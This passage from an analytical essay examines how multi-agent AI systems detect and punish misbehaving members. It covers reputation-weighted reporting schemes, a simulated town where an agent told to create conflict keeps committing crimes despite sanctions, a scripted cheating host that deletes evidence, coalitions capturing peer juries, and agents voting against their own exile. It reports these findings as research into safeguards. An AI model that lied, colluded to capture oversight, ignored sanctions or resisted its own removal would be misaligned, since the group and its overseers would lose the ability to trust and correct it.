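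EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and was the only procedure that never scored below 1.7. In eight combinations, it also used less computation for checking than Checked did. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect should therefore prefer it, as Ye and Steinhardt recommend.

The score may not show how much harm a procedure does when violators are rare. Suppose a procedure removes 60% of violators and 20% of honest agents, for a score of about 3. In a population of 100 that is half violators, it removes 30 violators and 10 honest agents. If only five of the 100 are violators, it removes 3 violators and 19 honest agents. Fewer liars would file fewer false reports, so the 20% would probably fall, but honest reporters and the checker would still make mistakes.

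### How a reporter loses its reputation

RepVote estimates an agent's reliability from its past reports. If v of them passed the check and f failed it, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3, or 0.67. After one valid and two false reports, its reputation is 3/6, or 0.50. This is a mild penalty for an agent that lies two times out of three, and an attacker can keep its reputation from falling much further by mixing in more true reports.

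EscRepVote replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so the first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. With k = 3, the same agent falls to 3 / (3 + 1 + 9), or 0.23. The table shows results for an agent that files one valid report for every two false ones. In the middle column, every false report counts three times, with no escalation.

| Reports so far | RepVote | Triple penalty | EscRepVote, k = 3 |
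|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's total. When the total reaches 0.67, a check takes place and the total returns to zero. A new agent can trigger a check with one report, while an agent with a reputation of 0.23 needs three.

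This protects honest agents from repeated accusations. Suppose an attacker reports the same innocent agent in each of 15 rounds, and the checker wrongly confirms 5% of the false reports it examines. Under Checked, all 15 reports are checked, and the agent has a 54% chance of being removed. RepVote allows only six checks, which lowers the chance to 26%. EscRepVote allows four, in rounds 1, 3, 7 and 14, which lowers it to 19%.

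The protection depends on stable identities, because an attacker that can rejoin under a new name regains the initial reputation of 0.67. Several attackers can also take turns, each using its initial reputation to trigger a check.

Escalation has another drawback, which does not show up in 15 rounds. If an honest agent is wrong in 10% of its reports, its reputation under EscRepVote falls to 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, because the penalty grows with each mistake. Under RepVote, its reputation would be about 0.90 at both points. A permanent system would have to stop counting old mistakes, or it would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters.

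### Certain proof and an offender that does not care

Accurate reports help only if they change behaviour or stop the offender. In their rebuilt version of the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let victims and witnesses report crimes from anywhere. In one condition, a report succeeded with a probability based on how often Australian police resolve such crimes. In the other, every action left a signed entry in a record, which could prove any real crime. A proven report led to an immediate sanction. Each column totals five runs of two simulated days.

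| | Witness evidence | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 | 36 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |

Anchor, the agent whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

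Offenders could expect to gain more influence than they lost, even when a signed record made proof certain. According to a rough calculation by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, an offender gained 80 units of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With one crime in three reported, the expected loss was about 69 units under the signed record and 34 with witness evidence. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes under the signed record, or 78% with witness evidence.

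A higher reporting rate might have deterred the other agents but probably not Anchor, which treated a report in its reasoning as more conflict rather than as a penalty. The other agents committed fewer crimes under the signed record, but in that condition they were also told that a reported crime "is always proven", while in the other they were told only that it might be. That statement may have deterred them as much as the signed record itself.

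In other runs, the platform blocked every criminal action before it took effect, so there were no crimes. This works against an offender that ignores penalties, but the rule has to cover every harmful action. When the platform allowed a limited amount of each crime, agents in one run reached the limit for intimidation and then started punching. A rule about actions also cannot detect lies in permitted messages.

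### When the host cheats

All of these procedures rely on an honest operator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed this assumption in their town of three organisations. In two of their four conditions, the organisation that included Anchor hosted the platform, decided which actions to refuse, kept the only log and judged every report.

When this host cheated, it let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence. Every four hours, it also had one of its agents accuse a random innocent agent from another organisation. The researchers scripted the cheating, so the experiment tests the platform's design, not whether a model would choose to cheat.

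| Platform | Crimes | False reports upheld | Wrongful sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | none filed | 0 |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 | 55 |
| Shared record, no cheating | 0 | none filed | 0 |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 | 0 |

Agents filed 42 complaints against the cheating host's members, and the host upheld none. Fifteen of the complaints came from the host's own agents, because Anchor committed 39 of the 71 crimes against members of its own organisation.

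With the shared record, every organisation kept its own copy of the signed entries and checked each one. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's confirmed that the crime was on record. The cheating organisation therefore had no vote on its own agents' actions and could not convict another organisation's agents by itself.

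The unanimity rule creates a weakness that the experiment did not test. One organisation could halt the whole town by refusing to accept any action by the other two. It could also protect another organisation's offender by denying that a crime was on record. Two dishonest organisations could convict agents of the third. The scripted cheater did none of this, because it applied the rules honestly to the other organisations' agents. Two of the three researchers also designed the protocol behind the shared record, although they published their predictions, code and data.

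### Juries and their capture

A group can also let its members judge each other. Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (2026) with 100 agents and 71 conjectures, the same numbers as in its earlier study of cheating. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, mostly with Gemini 4 models.

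Without means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With enforcement, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without sanctioning any honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. But a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries and use them to expel honest members.

A calculation shows why half is a natural limit. Suppose jurors are agents chosen at random, honest jurors always judge correctly, and coalition members always vote for the coalition's interests. The table shows how often the coalition has a majority on the jury.

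| Coalition's share of agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Larger juries protect the group from a small coalition, but not from one that makes up half the group or more. A coalition can also use the juries it controls to expel honest agents, which increases its share of the group. If it starts with 50 of 100 agents and expels ten honest ones, its share rises to 56%, and its chance of controlling a jury of five rises to 60%.

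Requiring more votes for a conviction protects the innocent but helps the guilty. If a coalition makes up 40% of the population and a jury has five members, a simple majority vote convicts an innocent target of the coalition 32% of the time and acquits one of its own guilty members equally often. If all five jurors must agree, wrongful convictions fall to 1%, but 92% of the coalition's guilty members are acquitted.

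EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted capture better than ordinary peer juries. Their advantage presumably depends on who appoints them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's experiment with rival copies of Claude, some agents agreed to settle their dispute with a performance contest. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

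### Why agents vote against exile

A group may also decide on removal by a vote of all its members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents at a lake propose laws as short computer programs. A test run shows what each law would do, and a majority can then enact it. Every agent needs 7 units of fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, enough for four agents, so an agent has to leave or starve unless the group has savings.

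When fish were plentiful, the community lasted and nobody starved in 75.0% of runs where agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% where they could not, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the shares were 2.5% and zero. Laws that would immediately exile a named agent made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed.

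Support for an exile law depended heavily on its wording and timing. In one experiment, agents voted on versions of the same law. It passed 8% of the time when the test run showed which agent would have to leave at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most could describe the removal in their own words. The agents seem to have objected to exiling a particular agent immediately rather than to exile in general.

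Agents also protected themselves from removal. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own exile law 85% of the time when the test run named another agent, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. But adding a single sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A reminder that removal required due process discouraged votes for exile more than a warning that the removed agent would die.

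When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every exile proposal took effect, but only 15% of groups in the harshest version met the same standard of survival. The share was higher, at 27.5%, when groups either reasoned at length before deciding or started with 100 units in a common treasury. Reasoning led groups to propose and pass more exile laws, so although it weakened enforcement in the free-riding experiment, it does not always do so. The treasury let most of the successful groups keep all five members.

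These votes were mainly about scarcity. The experimenters planted no hostile member, so the agents may have been reluctant to exile a member that had done nothing wrong. They might vote more readily against a proven attacker, especially if they lost nothing by removing it.

### Penalties that arrive late

An exile law is easier to pass later, but by then it may be useless. In the lake experiment, all seven groups that first removed a member by round three survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round six or later. This is weak evidence, because healthier groups may have been able to act earlier, though the lake's arithmetic also favours early removal.

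Late penalties can also make misconduct rise and fall in waves. Suppose that a group's penalties keep violations at 20%. If the share is higher, the group becomes stricter and some violators stop. If it is lower, the group relaxes and some members start again. Let x be the percentage of violators, d the delay in rounds, and k the strength of the response:

x(next round) = x(now) − k × (x(d rounds ago) − 20)

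With k = 0.8 and no delay, a rise to 30% soon disappears, with the share falling to 22%, then 20.4%, then 20.1%. If the delay is two rounds and the share has been at 30% for several rounds, it drops to 4% by round four because the group is still reacting to the earlier violations. The group then relaxes for too long, and the share reaches 42% in round eight. The swings keep growing until the share hits zero and the formula no longer applies.

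A longer delay therefore requires a gentler response. The swings die out if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one round, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two. If a group makes its penalties harsher because they seem to come too late, it may only make the next wave larger.

### Wrongful removal and tolerated harm

Suppose a hostile member would lose a group 6 points a round, an honest member would contribute 2, and 20 rounds remain. If p is the chance that a suspect is hostile, removing it prevents an expected loss of 120p but gives up an expected gain of 40 × (1 − p). Removal is better than doing nothing if p is above 25%.

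This threshold is too low if removal also rewards false reporting. In Ye and Steinhardt's competitive environments, every honest agent that disappeared left more votes or customers for the liars. If a group often removes members on weak evidence, its hostile members have a reason to make more false reports.

A temporary suspension is usually a better first step than permanent removal if somebody can check the report. If the check takes two rounds, a wrongful suspension loses 4 points, instead of the 40 lost to a wrongful removal. Not counting any points lost by running the check, checking first saves an expected 27 points when the suspect has a 25% chance of being hostile, but only 3.6 when the chance is 90%.

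*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, after a verified breach, every agent that deals with the offender should restrict what it lets the offender do, in proportion to the breach, and restore the offender's standing once it has made amends. These sanctions suit an agent that made a mistake. They also suit one that copied a cheat, since Vaid's results suggest that clearing its memory may be enough. But Anchor kept committing crimes after dozens of sanctions, so a member like that has to lose the ability to do harm.

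If the group could lose 1,000 points from one hostile act, a two-round suspension is worthwhile even when the chance of hostility is only 0.4%. But if the group suspends members on such weak evidence, a hostile agent could keep two honest members suspended at all times by falsely reporting a different member every round. The group would then lose 4 points a round, two-thirds of the damage the agent could do directly, unless it gave the agent's reports less weight as they proved false.
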